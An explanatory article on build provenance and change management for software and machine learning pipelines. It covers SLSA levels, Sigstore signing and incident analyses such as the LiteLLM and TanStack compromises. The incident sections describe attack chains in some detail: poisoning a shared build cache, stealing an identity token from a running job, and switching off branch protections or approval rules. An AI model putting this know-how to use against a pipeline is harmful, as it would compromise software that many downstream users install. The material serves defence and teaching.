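# Build provenance and change management controls for machine learning development pipelines

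## How software and models are produced, and where tampering can enter

Build provenance is a signed record of which system produced a piece of software or a machine learning model, from which inputs, and by which process. Change management is the set of rules for who may alter those inputs. Both are part of software supply chain security, which covers what can go wrong between a programmer writing code and another computer running it. The two depend on each other. Provenance can trace a finished program to one version of its source code, but that is of little use if anyone could have altered the source.

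The field's main framework is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa"), a specification that grades how well a producer protects its software against tampering. It belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Google published the first version in 2021, and its engineers have since applied the same ideas to AI models.

### From a code change to a running service

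A programmer fixing a bug in a payment service edits a file on her own machine and saves the edit as a commit, a recorded change with an author, a date and a description. She sends the commit to a side branch in a source repository, where a source control system such as GitHub keeps it alongside every earlier version. After a colleague reviews and approves the change, the system merges it into the protected branch, a line of development that people can change only by satisfying set rules. The team makes its releases from the protected branch.

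The next step is the build. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) defines an artifact as any set of bits that can go into or come out of software, such as a code library, a dataset, a mobile app or an AI model. A build is any process that turns input artifacts, plus some parameters, into output artifacts. In the payment example, a build platform fetches the source code, downloads the dependencies (packages that other people wrote and that the service needs), runs the build steps and uploads the resulting package to a store called a registry. The company's servers download the package from the registry and run it.

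Every handover depends on an unchecked assumption. One is that the repository served the build platform the code the colleague approved. Another is that the package the servers get from the registry is the one the build platform made. Two cryptographic techniques replace some of these assumptions with checks.

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from the bytes of a file. Changing a single byte gives a different hash. With a strong algorithm such as SHA-256, nobody has a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. With the older MD5 algorithm, attackers can construct such files and pass off a malicious one as harmless. A hash shows whether a file has changed, but a digital signature is needed to show who made it. The signer computes the signature from the file's hash and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature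 was made for that file with that private key.

A bare signature might mean "we built this" or "this passed our tests", so the signer and user have to agree beforehand on which. An attestation makes the claim explicit in a signed, machine-readable statement about an identified artifact, and build provenance is one type of attestation. Neither a signature nor an attestation proves that the file is harmless or that the person who used the key was its rightful owner.

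### From a dataset to a model in service

A model is roughly code plus weights. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that determine how strongly each part of an input influences the output. Training adjusts them until the model's predictions are close to the answers in the training data.

Developers first copy training datasets into local storage, then remove duplicates, fill gaps, add labels and sometimes generate extra examples with another model. The resulting dataset differs from the one they collected. An attacker can plant harmful examples before or during collection, and a human labeller can deliberately mislabel examples. Training runs on large software libraries such as PyTorch or JAX, and a flaw or backdoor in a library can affect every model trained with it. During a long training run, developers periodically save the model's weights in files called checkpoints.

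Most developers who need a large model start with someone else's pretrained model and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. For example, a developer might fine-tune a general image model to spot abnormalities in X-rays. The new developer inherits whatever the earlier one put in, including any backdoor. Some models are also trained on the scores human raters give their answers, and a malicious rater can use those scores to push the model in a chosen direction.

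The developer then converts the model for use. Serialization writes it into a file that other programs can load. Files that use pickle, a storage format built into Python, can run code on the machine that opens them, and Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend the SafeTensors format instead. Quantization shrinks the model by converting its weights to low-precision integers, so it runs faster and on smaller devices. The developer uploads the result to a model hub such as Hugging Face, and a server downloads it to answer requests. Each conversion makes a new file with a new hash, so a user can't verify the quantized copy from the original checkpoint's signature unless someone has also recorded the conversion.

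Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that a training run can count as a build. The training library, code and datasets correspond to the sources and dependencies, and the finished model to the package. The comparison is good enough for finding weak points, even though developers seldom script a training run as fully as they script a compilation.

Tampering is harder to detect in models than in other software. An engineer who suspects a program can take it apart and work out what it does, but nobody can do that by looking through a model's weights, and testing covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs. The malicious models found in 2023 and early 2024 were cruder attacks that disguised dangerous code as freely shared models, and a scanner has at least a chance of catching those. To protect against altered weights, developers have to rely more on the record of how the model was made.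 After a break-in on a training platform, they can also use that record to identify which models to examine and retrain.

### Integrity, confidentiality and the second person

This section is about integrity, which SLSA defines as protection against tampering or unauthorized modification at any stage of the software's life. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality, which means keeping something secret, but not integrity, because the original file is unchanged and its hash and signatures are still valid. Provenance does not protect against this kind of theft. Some controls protect both confidentiality and integrity, because an account that can read the weights can often overwrite them too.

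Tampering comes from insiders who misuse their legitimate access and from outsiders, who may take over an account by stealing a password or an access token (a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password). Both look much the same in the source control system, where a known user appears to be taking permitted actions. This is why rules that require a second person to approve changes are appealing.

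Such rules take two forms. Two-party review requires two trusted people to agree to a change before the system accepts it. Two-party authorization requires another person's approval before anyone can get into a sensitive system, such as the machines that run builds. SLSA's *Requirements*, an early draft of the specification, lists the two separately. Its source code requirements call for two trusted people to agree to every change, while its common requirements call for all access to the platforms to be rare, logged and approved by more than one party. A company can have the first control without the second if it reviews every line of code but lets an administrator log in alone to the server that stores it.

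In October 2026, a break-in at LiteLLM, an open-source tool that developers use to call many AI models, tested both kinds of rules. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced it to a key that the company had exposed in May and failed to revoke. The key led the attacker to an access token of the owner of the company's GitHub organization, and from there to tokens of two engineers. The attacker first tried to get a malicious change to the release system approved as an ordinary proposal. This failed because the repository tightly restricted who could approve changes, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn the restrictions off.

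Publishing a release normally required one engineer and a special account tied to a physical device in the office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to allow any two engineers, and the attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it. The package stayed on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, for about two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The relaxed rule does not fully explain the attack because, as Wang acknowledges, the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the second approval altogether. A two-person approval check can confirm only that two accounts were used, and an administrator can usually turn it off.

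### The threat points in SLSA

SLSA uses the letters A to I to label the places where things can go wrong, from the producer to the user, and gives a known case for each.

Point A is the producer. SpySheriff, for example, was marketed as anti-spyware but was malicious. Pipeline controls do not help when the pipeline's owner is the adversary, and under SLSA, users must judge for themselves whether to trust the producer.

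Point B is authoring and review, where someone can submit a malicious change through the normal process. In September 2021 a single commit to a private repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency platform, replaced the wallet address on its auction site with the attacker's own, according to Sonatype's *$3 Million Cryptocurrency Heist Stemmed from a Malicious GitHub Commit*. The proceeds of one auction, 864.8 ether or roughly $3 million, went to the attacker's wallet. SushiSwap's technology chief blamed an anonymous contractor, as CoinDesk (2021) reported. According to SLSA, two-person review could have caught the change. It probably could have, though a reviewer would have seen one long string of characters replaced by another and would have had to ask why. The table of cases in Google's *Introducing SLSA, an End-to-End Framework for Supply Chain Integrity* (2021) used a different example for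 this point, in which a researcher deliberately sent flawed patches to the Linux kernel and two-person review caught most of them but not all.

At point C the attacker compromises the source control system itself and can then bypass the review rules it enforces. The PHP project, which maintains a widely used programming language, ran its own source code server. An attacker compromised that server and inserted two malicious commits.

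Point D covers builds from the wrong source or with the wrong settings. The usual example is The Great Suspender, a browser extension whose published version did not come from its purported source code. The LiteLLM attacker did something similar by pointing the release system at another repository.

Point E is the build process. Intruders attacked it at SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, by planting a program on the build platform that injected malicious behaviour during each build. The attack, discovered in 2020, opened backdoors into thousands of companies and the US government. Reviewers could have read every line in the repository without finding the harmful code, because it was added after the stage they reviewed.

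An attacker at point F, publication, needs no access to the source or the build. In one case, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the cloud storage from which customers of Codecov, a software testing company, downloaded directly. SLSA rates tampering at this point the most direct of the threats because it is the easiest to carry out. Provenance would have shown that the file did not come from the expected build, but only if someone had checked it. An attacker who can edit the list of expected sources can defeat that check by adding a malicious repository, so SLSA recommends two-party review for changes to the list.

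The remaining points are closer to the user. Point G is the distribution channel. A researcher showed that people running copies of popular registries could have served malicious packages from them. Point H is package selection. For example, an attacker might upload a package with a name similar to Browserify, a popular programming tool, in the hope that users will mistype the name. Point I is unsafe use, such as leaving a default password in place.

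Dependencies have no letter because the whole list applies again to each of them. This matters more for models than for ordinary programs. SLSA reserves the word "source" for what people have directly written or reviewed, and people have rarely reviewed a training set of web pages. Such a dataset fits better as a dependency. SLSA does not yet explicitly address dependencies, and an artifact's level does not indicate the levels of its inputs.

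Other gaps in SLSA are deliberate. It does not assess code quality. Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library that was as many as twelve layers deep in other software, involved no tampering, so every affected program could have had flawless provenance. SLSA also does not address collusion between two trusted people, reviewers who approve changes without reading them, or harmful changes that look harmless. It does not cover lookalike package names or unsafe use of software, and it does not yet cover code or packages that become unavailable.

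### How the specification changed

SLSA grew out of Binary Authorization for Borg, an internal Google control that by 2021 was mandatory for all of the company's production workloads. SLSA's draft version 0.1 had a single series of levels, from SLSA 1 to SLSA 4, that combined requirements for source code and builds. Only SLSA 4 required two-person review, so a project with one maintainer could not get past SLSA 3, however good its build platform was.

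SLSA (2023) announced version 1.0, the first stable release, in April of that year. It divided the levels into tracks so that a weakness in one area would not hold back recognition of progress in another, as SLSA's *Security levels* explains. Only the Build track was ready. SLSA called the release "less ambitious" than the draft because it postponed the old top level and all requirements for source code. Source code requirements returned as a Source track in version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released in November of that year.

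The meaning of an older SLSA claim therefore depends on which version it refers to. "SLSA 3" under the draft included a verified history of changes to the source, whereas "Build Level 3" since 2023 covers only the build, so a producer can reach it with code that no second person has read. Tracks for dependencies and the build environment were still in development when version 1.2 came out.

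## Build provenance and the SLSA build levels

The Build track grades a build mainly by how hard its record would be to fake. A company could try to manage without records by restricting its build platform to code from the official repository and its registry to packages from the build platform. SLSA advises against relying on this alone, because such settings are almost impossible to get right and keep right, and someone nearly always ends up on the access list. A signed record lets a user check each package directly.

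### The provenance record

Build provenance normally uses a format from in-toto, a framework for securing the steps of a software supply chain. The core of an in-toto attestation is the predicate, which holds the claim. A statement links the predicate to the artifacts it describes, called the subject, and gives the predicate's type so that software can interpret it. A signed envelope wraps the statement. Most envelopes have one signature but some have several, according to Xygeni's *Attestation format*.

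In-toto leaves the content of the predicate open, and SLSA defines it for builds. An invented statement for version 2.4.0 of the payment service might look like this, with shortened hashes, and with simple names in place of the web addresses that real records use:

```
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "payments-2.4.0.tar.gz",
      "digest": { "sha256": "9f2c...41ab" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "slsa-provenance-v1",
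  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "example-ci-workflow-v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "example-co/payments",
        "ref": "main",
        "workflow": "release.yml"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "example-co/payments",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "7be0...c3d9" } },
        { "name": "currency-tables-3.1",
          "digest": { "sha256": "c07d...52e8" } }
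      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "example-ci-hosted" },
      "metadata": { "invocationId": "run-48213" }
    }
  }
}
```

The subject gives the package's name and hash. The name is only a label, and the hash ties the record to one particular file.

The build type identifies the template for the build, which determines how to read the other fields. Here it might mean "fetch this repository at this branch and run the steps in the named workflow file". SLSA recommends that the build type cover anything that is the same for every build, so that the record stays short.

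External parameters are the inputs that somebody outside the platform can set. SLSA treats them as untrusted, so a verifier has to check them. If a platform let users type in compiler settings for each build, those settings would have to be recorded as external parameters, and every verifier would have to decide which ones were safe. Keeping the settings in a file in the repository avoids this problem, because a verifier who checks the repository also checks the settings. The platform may also record internal parameters, which it sets itself. They help with debugging, but a verifier who trusts the platform can ignore them.

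Resolved dependencies are the artifacts that the build fetched. The branch name "main" points to a different commit each time someone changes the code, so the first entry in the example records which commit the build used. SLSA requires only a best effort at completeness, even at the highest current level, so the build may still have used a package that is missing from the list. Anyone looking for known vulnerabilities instead needs a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product.

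The provenance record normally omits traffic between the build and the platform's caches, which store files from earlier builds to save time. Users have to trust the builder to have handled that traffic properly, which became important in May 2026.

The builder identity represents everything a user must trust to run the build faithfully and record it accurately, including the service's hardware and staff. The record has no field for a SLSA level, so a verifier works out the level from the builder identity. A platform with a more secure and a less secure mode must therefore give each mode its own identity. The remaining field in the example identifies the run, which lets an investigator find the logs.

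SLSA allows the build steps to supply the subject's hash without the platform checking it, on the grounds that a false hash is harmless. Suppose an attacker runs a build from her own repository and reports the hash of the genuine payment package as its output. The resulting record links the genuine package to the wrong repository, so a verifier rejects it. To do damage, she needs a record linking a malicious package to the right repository, but the platform fills in the repository itself. This reasoning no longer holds once an attacker's code is running inside the official build, where it can make a malicious file and report its true hash.

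### Signing with Sigstore

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, creates a new private key for each signing and then discards it. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, uses Sigstore for its provenance. If a platform instead signed every record with one private key that it kept for years, a thief who copied the key could sign false records until somebody noticed.

The build job first requests a short-lived identity token from its platform, using the OpenID Connect standard. The platform signs the token, which identifies the running workflow and its repository. The signing program then creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the workflow and expires after about ten minutes. The program signs the provenance statement with the private key and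 then discards the key.

A public log called Rekor records the signature and the time. Nobody can remove an entry without being detected, so a verifier can confirm long afterwards that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. Project owners can also check the log for unexpected signatures.

Because every key is new, the verifier has to recognize an identity instead of a key. In SLSA's sample configuration, for example, one of the trusted builders is a particular shared workflow on GitHub. The weak point is therefore the job's identity token rather than the key, since an attacker who obtains it can sign as that job until the token expires. npm also accepts this kind of token as permission to publish, an arrangement called trusted publishing.

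### Checking a package against its record

Before the payment company's servers can check a record, the company has to list the builders it recognizes, how each one signs, and the highest SLSA level it trusts each one to meet. That level can be lower than the one the builder claims. In SLSA's sample configuration, one builder claims level 3, but the verifier trusts it only to level 2.

When a new package arrives, the server does the following:

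1. It checks the envelope's signature against the list. If someone has edited the record since the platform signed it, this check fails.
2. It computes the package's hash and compares it with the subject. This catches a modified package that somebody uploaded with the original's record.
3. It looks up the signer and the builder together, because a signer may vouch only for certain builders. GitHub can sign for GitHub Actions, its build platform, but not for Google Cloud Build. If the server doesn't recognize the pair, it treats the package as level 1 at best.
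4. It compares the build type, source repository and external parameters with the values it expects for this package, and rejects any parameter it doesn't recognize.

The fourth step requires the company to use some judgement. It guards against builds from the wrong source or with the wrong settings, such as a build of an unreviewed experimental branch, or a debugging workflow run in place of the release workflow. Such builds can still produce authentic, correctly signed records.

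The producer can supply the expected values if it has a secure way to communicate them. The verifier can also accept the first version of a package on trust and raise an alert when a later record differs. The Go programming language avoids most of the problem because a package's name is the address of its source repository.

A registry that checks packages at upload protects all of its users at once. That doesn't help if an intruder later replaces files in the registry, so SLSA also describes checks by the user at download. A user might also check the package's dependencies, and their dependencies, but has to stop somewhere, since compilers are built with other compilers. So that users don't have to repeat this work, a verifier they trust can publish its results in a signed verification summary.

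### Levels 0 to 3

The build levels differ in who could still falsify the provenance record. SLSA's *Build* gives the requirements for each level and the attacks that level addresses. In its 2026 commentary on the TanStack attack, SLSA says levels 2 and 3 differ in whom the user trusts.

| Build level | Requirement | What it stops, if someone checks | Whom the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Everyone who handles the software |
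| 1 | The platform generates provenance, which may be unsigned and incomplete | Mistakes, such as releasing from the wrong commit | The producer, and anyone able to replace the package and its record |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Changes to the package or record after the build | The platform, and each developer who can influence the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds and keeps signing secrets away from build steps | Tampering during the build by other builds, project insiders or people with stolen credentials | The platform and its administrators |

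Provenance at level 1 is trivial to forge, and SLSA recommends this level for tracing and rebuilding software. At level 2, forgery takes deliberate effort, though possibly not much. According to SLSA, this should deter people with something to lose, such as an employee who could be fired. At level 3, an attacker has to exploit a weakness in the build platform, which SLSA considers beyond the abilities of most adversaries.

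The amount of work needed to move up a level varies widely. *Verified Builds*, a guide to SLSA and Sigstore, describes level 1 as often requiring only a single setting in the build service. Level 2 takes little work for a team that already uses a hosted service but a lot for one that runs its own. Level 3 takes substantial engineering, most of it done by the platform's operator.

### Why level 3 isolates builds

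A build platform runs code that its operator did not write, because its customers, whom SLSA calls tenants, decide what each build does. A build step can be almost any program. A separate part of the platform, the control plane, starts each build. Level 2 requires the control plane to produce the provenance and requires some protection against tenants who try to tamper with it, but SLSA doesn't set a minimum strength for that protection until level 3.

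The most basic rule is that build steps must not have access to the secrets that authenticate the provenance. If the signing key is on the machine that runs the steps, malicious code there can write and sign a false record that a verifier cannot distinguish from a genuine one.

The other rules keep builds from affecting one another, even when they belong to the same project. SLSA gives the example of a platform that runs a project's builds on one machine under one user account. A malicious build could wait for a legitimate build to start and then swap its source files, and the provenance would still list the originals. Running the builds one after another on the same machine would not solve the problem, since the first could replace a tool that the second uses. Level 3 therefore requires a fresh environment for each build.

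A shared cache can carry tampered files into a fresh build environment. In another of SLSA's examples, an attacker compiles the source file for a login check, using a setting that makes the check always succeed. If the cache identifies the compiled result only by its source file, later builds will use the altered version. At level 3, a build's output must be identical whether or not it uses the cache. The platform can ensure this by identifying each cache entry by all the inputs that produced it and controlling who can write to the cache.

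Finally, a level 3 build platform must prevent anyone from accessing a running build from outside unless the provenance records the access. Some platforms, for example, let a project's owner log in to a build to fix a problem. That access must be listed among the external parameters, where a verifier would see an unexpected parameter and reject the package.

*From 0 to SLSA Level 3* suggests a quick way to test a platform, by checking whether an attacker who fully controls a build job can still get a trusted attestation from it. A platform that signs inside the job fails this test. Read literally, however, the test is stricter than level 3 requires. An attacker on a level 3 platform can't falsify the repository or the builder in the record, but she can still alter the package, and the platform will then sign an accurate record of the build that produced it.

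SLSA acknowledges that level 3 ensures only that a well-intentioned build runs securely. It does not stop a producer from designing a risky build, or protect against platform administrators, who may be able to enter build machines or use the signing keys. SLSA suggests asking the operator how many employees have such access and whether they need a second person's approval to use it. The operator can answer by publishing its own assessment or by hiring an auditor, whose evidence can stay private. A claim of level 3 therefore depends on someone's judgement of the platform.

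### Hermetic and reproducible builds

The 2021 draft of SLSA went further by requiring hermetic builds at its top level, which meant declaring every source, tool and dependency in advance by an unchangeable reference and running the build without network access. Users could set only the build's source and starting point as parameters, and the provenance had to list every dependency. Builds also had to be reproducible, giving the same bytes from the same inputs, unless the producer could justify an exception.

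Version 1.2 has no Build level 4 and includes none of these requirements. SLSA lists the draft's requirements as ones that "may or may not" return in a future Build level 4. Hermetic builds would need substantial changes to each build as well as to the platform. Reproducible builds are still one permitted way to meet the existing levels, since independent platforms can compare their results. However, according to SLSA, they do not address malicious source code, and some builds are hard to make reproducible.

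Leaving out hermetic builds weakened protection against attacks like the one in May 2026, which relied on a malicious program uploading from inside the build. Such a program cannot upload anything if the build has no network access.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. Its maintainers build the libraries on GitHub Actions and publish them on npm. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two per package, according to OSV's advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). Installing one ran a program that collected the user's credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm, then published infected versions of other packages the user maintained.

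The infection spread to more than 170 packages, by SLSA's count. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) lists among the affected packages some on both npm and PyPI that developers use to connect their software to Mistral AI's models. Many users install such packages on machines that also hold keys to cloud accounts.

traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces TanStack's own account of the attack, which Tanner Linsley wrote the same day. He describes a chain of three weaknesses, all of them necessary for the attack. First, outsiders could run code in TanStack's build environment by proposing a change, because a workflow automatically built each proposal to measure its effect on package size. The workflow's author had tried to keep this job separate and give it read-only permissions, but those permissions did not apply to the cache.

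The cache was the second weakness, because the release workflow used it too. The attacker's code put altered files there, and the attacker then emptied and closed the proposal, leaving nothing for a reviewer to see. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated, legitimate change. The merge started the release workflow, which loaded and ran the altered files.

The third weakness was that build steps could reach the job's identity token. The attacker's code took the token from the memory of the program running the job and used it to publish straight to npm. Nobody had modified the release workflow or stolen an npm password. The packages were published even though the malicious code had broken the project's tests, which caused the workflow to skip its normal publishing step and fail.

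Outside researchers raised the alarm about 20 minutes later. TanStack had no alerts of its own. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* reports that TanStack acknowledged the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the tests had not broken. The maintainers then had to wait for npm's staff to remove most of the versions, because npm does not let maintainers remove a version that other packages depend on.

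Kurmi published the provenance of one of the malicious packages. It correctly lists TanStack's repository, the main branch, the release workflow and a GitHub-hosted machine, and its signature was valid. A verifier following the four steps above would have accepted the package, even with careful expectations about the source.

### Did the attack defeat level 3?

Kurmi, writing for StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for build pipelines, said the malicious packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. He called the attack the first documented npm worm to produce validly attested packages. Infosecurity Magazine was among the outlets that repeated the Level 3 description, in *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. A reader could easily conclude that an attacker had beaten SLSA's highest level.

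SLSA's maintainers replied that the signatures were valid but the build level was too low. npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, which does not require builds to be isolated. The maintainers listed three level 3 rules that the platform had failed to enforce. One build had poisoned another's cache, the build steps could reach the signing identity, and an earlier build had influenced a later one. They wrote that a platform that met level 3 would have prevented the attack.

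They have an obvious interest in defending their framework, but the specification supports their view of the level. It forbids cache poisoning at level 3. It also requires that build steps have no access to the secrets used to authenticate provenance, and an identity token that can be exchanged for a signing certificate surely counts as one. The third violation adds less, because the influence on the later build came through the same cache. Kurmi's label also has a more basic problem, which is that a provenance record carries no level. A package can arrive with a level 3 attestation only if the verifier has decided to trust its builder to level 3. The builder in the published record was GitHub's ordinary hosted machine. At the time of the attack, GitHub's route to level 3 required developers to call a shared workflow instead of writing their own.

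Even a level 2 rating requires a rather generous reading of SLSA here. At that level the control plane, not the tenant, is supposed to generate the provenance. Kurmi found that the malicious program could obtain a certificate with the stolen token and write its own provenance statements from inside the build. The build can still be rated level 2 because the token that identifies the repository and workflow comes from GitHub, and because SLSA sets no minimum strength for the protection against tampering. A user who read "signed by the platform" would probably have expected stronger protection.

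Level 3 would have isolated the cache, so the release workflow would never have loaded the attacker's files. That alone would have stopped the attack, which needed all three weaknesses. Level 3 would also have kept the signing identity out of the program's reach, so the program couldn't have signed its own records even if it had got into the release by another route. The maintainers' claim seems right for the attack as it happened.

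Requiring level 3 would not have helped users distinguish the malicious releases from TanStack's genuine ones. Both came from the same builder, so the policy would have rejected them all. The SLSA project acknowledges that checking for the expected builder would not have helped either. The one anomaly it identifies is that both release runs had failed, and an alert for packages published by failed runs could have caught the attack within minutes. However, standard verification tools don't check whether a run failed, and Linsley counts the broken tests as luck, since a more careful attacker would have left them working.

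Level 3 also does not restrict which jobs may publish packages. If the attacker's code had reached a job that could publish but not sign provenance, it could still have uploaded a package without provenance, and only users who required provenance would have been safe. The workflow that ran outsiders' code is also outside SLSA's scope, as the maintainers acknowledge. Attackers can exploit the same mistake of running outsiders' code to steal publishing credentials without touching a release build.

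A more serious limit is that level 3 does not stop malicious code that arrives through a permitted route. If a company with a level 3 platform had downloaded one of the bad TanStack versions as an ordinary dependency that evening, its build would have run in a fresh environment, isolated from other builds and without access to the signing key. The malicious code would still have run inside that build and could have altered the company's own package. The platform would then have signed an unforgeable record of the correct repository and workflow. That record might not even have listed the bad dependency, since the list is complete only on a best-effort basis.

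The same applies if someone gets malicious code accepted into the source repository, though attestations about how the source changed can help there. Kurmi's broader point therefore also holds at level 3. Provenance confirms which pipeline made a package, but that pipeline may have been doing something its owner never intended. Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* makes much the same point about weak release workflows, where the attestation "just faithfully records a compromised build". *Verified Builds* is too hopeful when it says provenance makes a compromised pipeline visible. It does so when the attacker has to use the wrong repository, workflow or builder, but the TanStack attacker used the right ones. An independent rebuild from the same source could have shown the difference, because it would not have used the poisoned cache.

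The practical value of level 3 depends on how attackers usually get in. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* traces earlier cases to several root causes. In one case, a maintainer of popular npm packages fell for a fake email about two-factor authentication. In others, attackers used npm tokens they had already stolen. Build isolation would not have prevented either kind of break-in, but level 2 provenance might have limited the damage, because someone who uploads a package from their own computer can't produce a record from the official build. The survey also covers polyfill.io, where the attacker bought the project's web domain and GitHub organization. No build level helps against that, because the new owner controls the official source and can build from it properly. Level 3 adds most against attackers who can influence a build but can't change its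 source, which roughly describes what happened at TanStack.

GitHub has since closed some of these gaps. Its standard tool for fetching code into a workflow now blocks the common forms of the mistake TanStack made, unless the project opts out. GitHub (2026) introduced this on 18 June and scheduled it for older versions of the tool in July. In the same month, GitHub reports in a later review of its defences, it restricted the ability of less trusted workflows to change a shared cache. This addresses the cache problem for every project, whether or not its maintainers know about the danger. GitHub does not mention in the review any change that moves signing out of the build job.

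npm has also added staged publishing, which holds a new version until someone approves it with two-factor authentication. Linsley had complained that trusted publishing involved no review of individual releases, so that any code running in the right workflow could publish. Staged publishing would have left the TanStack packages waiting for a maintainer who had not asked for them, but it is optional, and projects have to turn it on.

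## How SLSA grades the management of source changes

A build platform at Build level 3 packages whatever code is in the repository, good or bad. SLSA's Source track covers the earlier stage, when people propose, approve and record changes. Its levels apply to revisions. The *Source* requirements define a revision as an unchangeable snapshot of a repository's files, together with details such as the author, the time and the revision it was based on. In Git, every commit is a revision.

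The requirements apply to two parties, the organization and the source control system. The organization is the people who own the repository and decide how its contents may change. The source control system enforces those decisions and issues the evidence. Any person or system that uses a revision, including the organization's own build platform, is a consumer.

SLSA also defines roles by their permissions. A trusted person is a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. An untrusted person may be able to propose changes and comment on them, but cannot approve them. An administrator is a human who can alter the history or the security settings. A trusted robot is automation that the organization has authorized to act in explicitly defined contexts, and no single person can influence its identity or code.

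### Source levels 1 to 4

| Source level | What the source control system does | What the organization does | What a consumer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Version control | Gives each repository and revision a unique identifier, displays the differences between revisions, and issues a summary of the level | Chooses a suitable system | That they have the exact revision they wanted |
| 2: History and provenance | Authenticates users, records every change to a branch, and issues provenance for each new revision | Restricts sensitive operations and forbids rewriting history or moving tags | Who changed the branch and when |
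| 3: Continuous technical controls | Enforces the organization's own rules on protected branches and records which ones applied | Chooses the rules, documents their meaning and keeps them switched on | Which rules the revision had to satisfy |
| 4: Two-party review | Refuses changes to protected branches unless two trusted people agree | Decides whom to trust and prevents anyone from controlling two reviewing accounts | That no one person could have made the change alone |

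SLSA level 1 is meant for organizations that still store their code in a non-standard way. A team that already uses Git meets most of the requirements, but its source control system must also issue the summary. A revision without this summary is at level 0, however carefully the team manages its code.

Level 2 makes the history hard to falsify by allowing a branch to move only to a revision that descends from the current one. This guards against an attack described in one of SLSA's examples. An attacker gets a malicious commit onto the main branch, waits for a release built from it, and then force-pushes, which overwrites the Git branch with a different history. Users then have the bad package, but the branch no longer contains the code that went into it.

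Tags need similar protection. A tag such as "release_1.2" is supposed to always point to the same revision, but Git lets users move it. An attacker could point it at a malicious commit on a branch with no controls, and everyone who asked for release 1.2 would get that commit.

Git lets programmers enter any name in the author field, so the source control system must record which authenticated user submitted the change. This record goes into the source provenance, a set of signed statements about how a revision came to exist and how it reached the branch. The system must issue these statements at the time of the change. SLSA doesn't prescribe a format for them because source control systems differ too much. One statement might describe the code review, and another how the contributors logged in.

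Level 3 adds whatever rules the organization has set for itself. In SLSA's example, a company's written process calls for thorough testing, but an engineer submits a feature with a serious flaw in code that no test covers. Level 3 requires the company to have its system enforce the process, for instance by refusing changes unless tests cover at least 95% of the code. SLSA sets no minimum for how demanding these rules must be, so they may differ widely between two branches at level 3, and a consumer has to look at the rules as well as the level.

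Published descriptions of levels 2 and 3 do not all agree. According to *What's new*, SLSA rearranged the levels between the first release candidate and the final text of version 1.2. The requirements now place source provenance at level 2, but SLSA's *Source* guidance on verification still describes systems as issuing detailed provenance from level 3, which is probably left over from the earlier arrangement.

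### What happens when a control lapses

SLSA requires controls to be enforced continuously, because a control that an administrator can briefly switch off gives little assurance unless somebody records the gap. Each control has a recorded starting revision, and any revision that enters the branch while the control is off resets the record.

Suppose the main branch of the payment service is at revision A when the team switches on a rule requiring a second engineer to approve every change. Revisions B, C and D follow, all approved. Then the service fails one night, and an administrator switches the rule off, pushes a fix as revision E and switches the rule back on. Revision F, the next morning, is an ordinary approved change.

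| Revision | Approval rule | Where the rule's record starts |
|---|---|---|
| A | Off | No record |
| B, C, D | On | B |
| E | Off | No record |
| F | On | F |

The record can't simply resume from B, because F is a snapshot of the whole repository and includes the code added in E. A colleague approved the small change between E and F, but perhaps nobody has reviewed E.

Consumers can easily miss this because the summary that most of them read has no field for the start of the record. SLSA lists adding the length of continuity as a possible future change. A customer who upgrades straight from D to F will see the same claims about both. To find the gap, the customer would have to read the source provenance or notice that E's summary lacks the claim.

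The administrator in the example meant well, but SLSA lists the same sequence as an attack, in which an administrator removes the protection, pushes a change and restores the protection to avoid detection. The LiteLLM attacker also turned off such restrictions. SLSA advises consumers to reject a system's claims unless they trust its safeguards against administrators, such as requiring two people to approve privileged actions or notifying maintainers when a control changes.

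SLSA permits one exception to continuity. An organization may erase material from the history to comply with the law or protect someone's privacy, and it may keep the log of the removal private. SLSA recommends that an administrator need at least one other trusted person to erase material. Erasing material from a Git history changes the identifier of every later revision, so customers who rely on those revisions may no longer be able to fetch them.

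### The two-party rule

At level 4, SLSA requires either that the uploader and the reviewer be two different trusted people, or that two different trusted people review a change someone else uploaded. An employee therefore needs one colleague's approval, while an outside volunteer needs two trusted reviewers. A coding agent that submits changes from its own account also needs two human reviewers, unless the organization has made it a trusted robot.

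The rule counts people, so one person with two accounts must not be able to satisfy it. The usual loophole is a robot account, in which an engineer who controls a robot with permission to contribute code has it propose her change and then approves the change herself. SLSA suggests barring robots from contributing or reviewing, or asking for more human reviews when one is involved.

Approval applies only to the final revision. Without this condition, an attacker could send a harmless change to a colleague, wait for approval and then add malicious code before merging. The usual safeguard is for the system to cancel existing approvals whenever the proposal changes.

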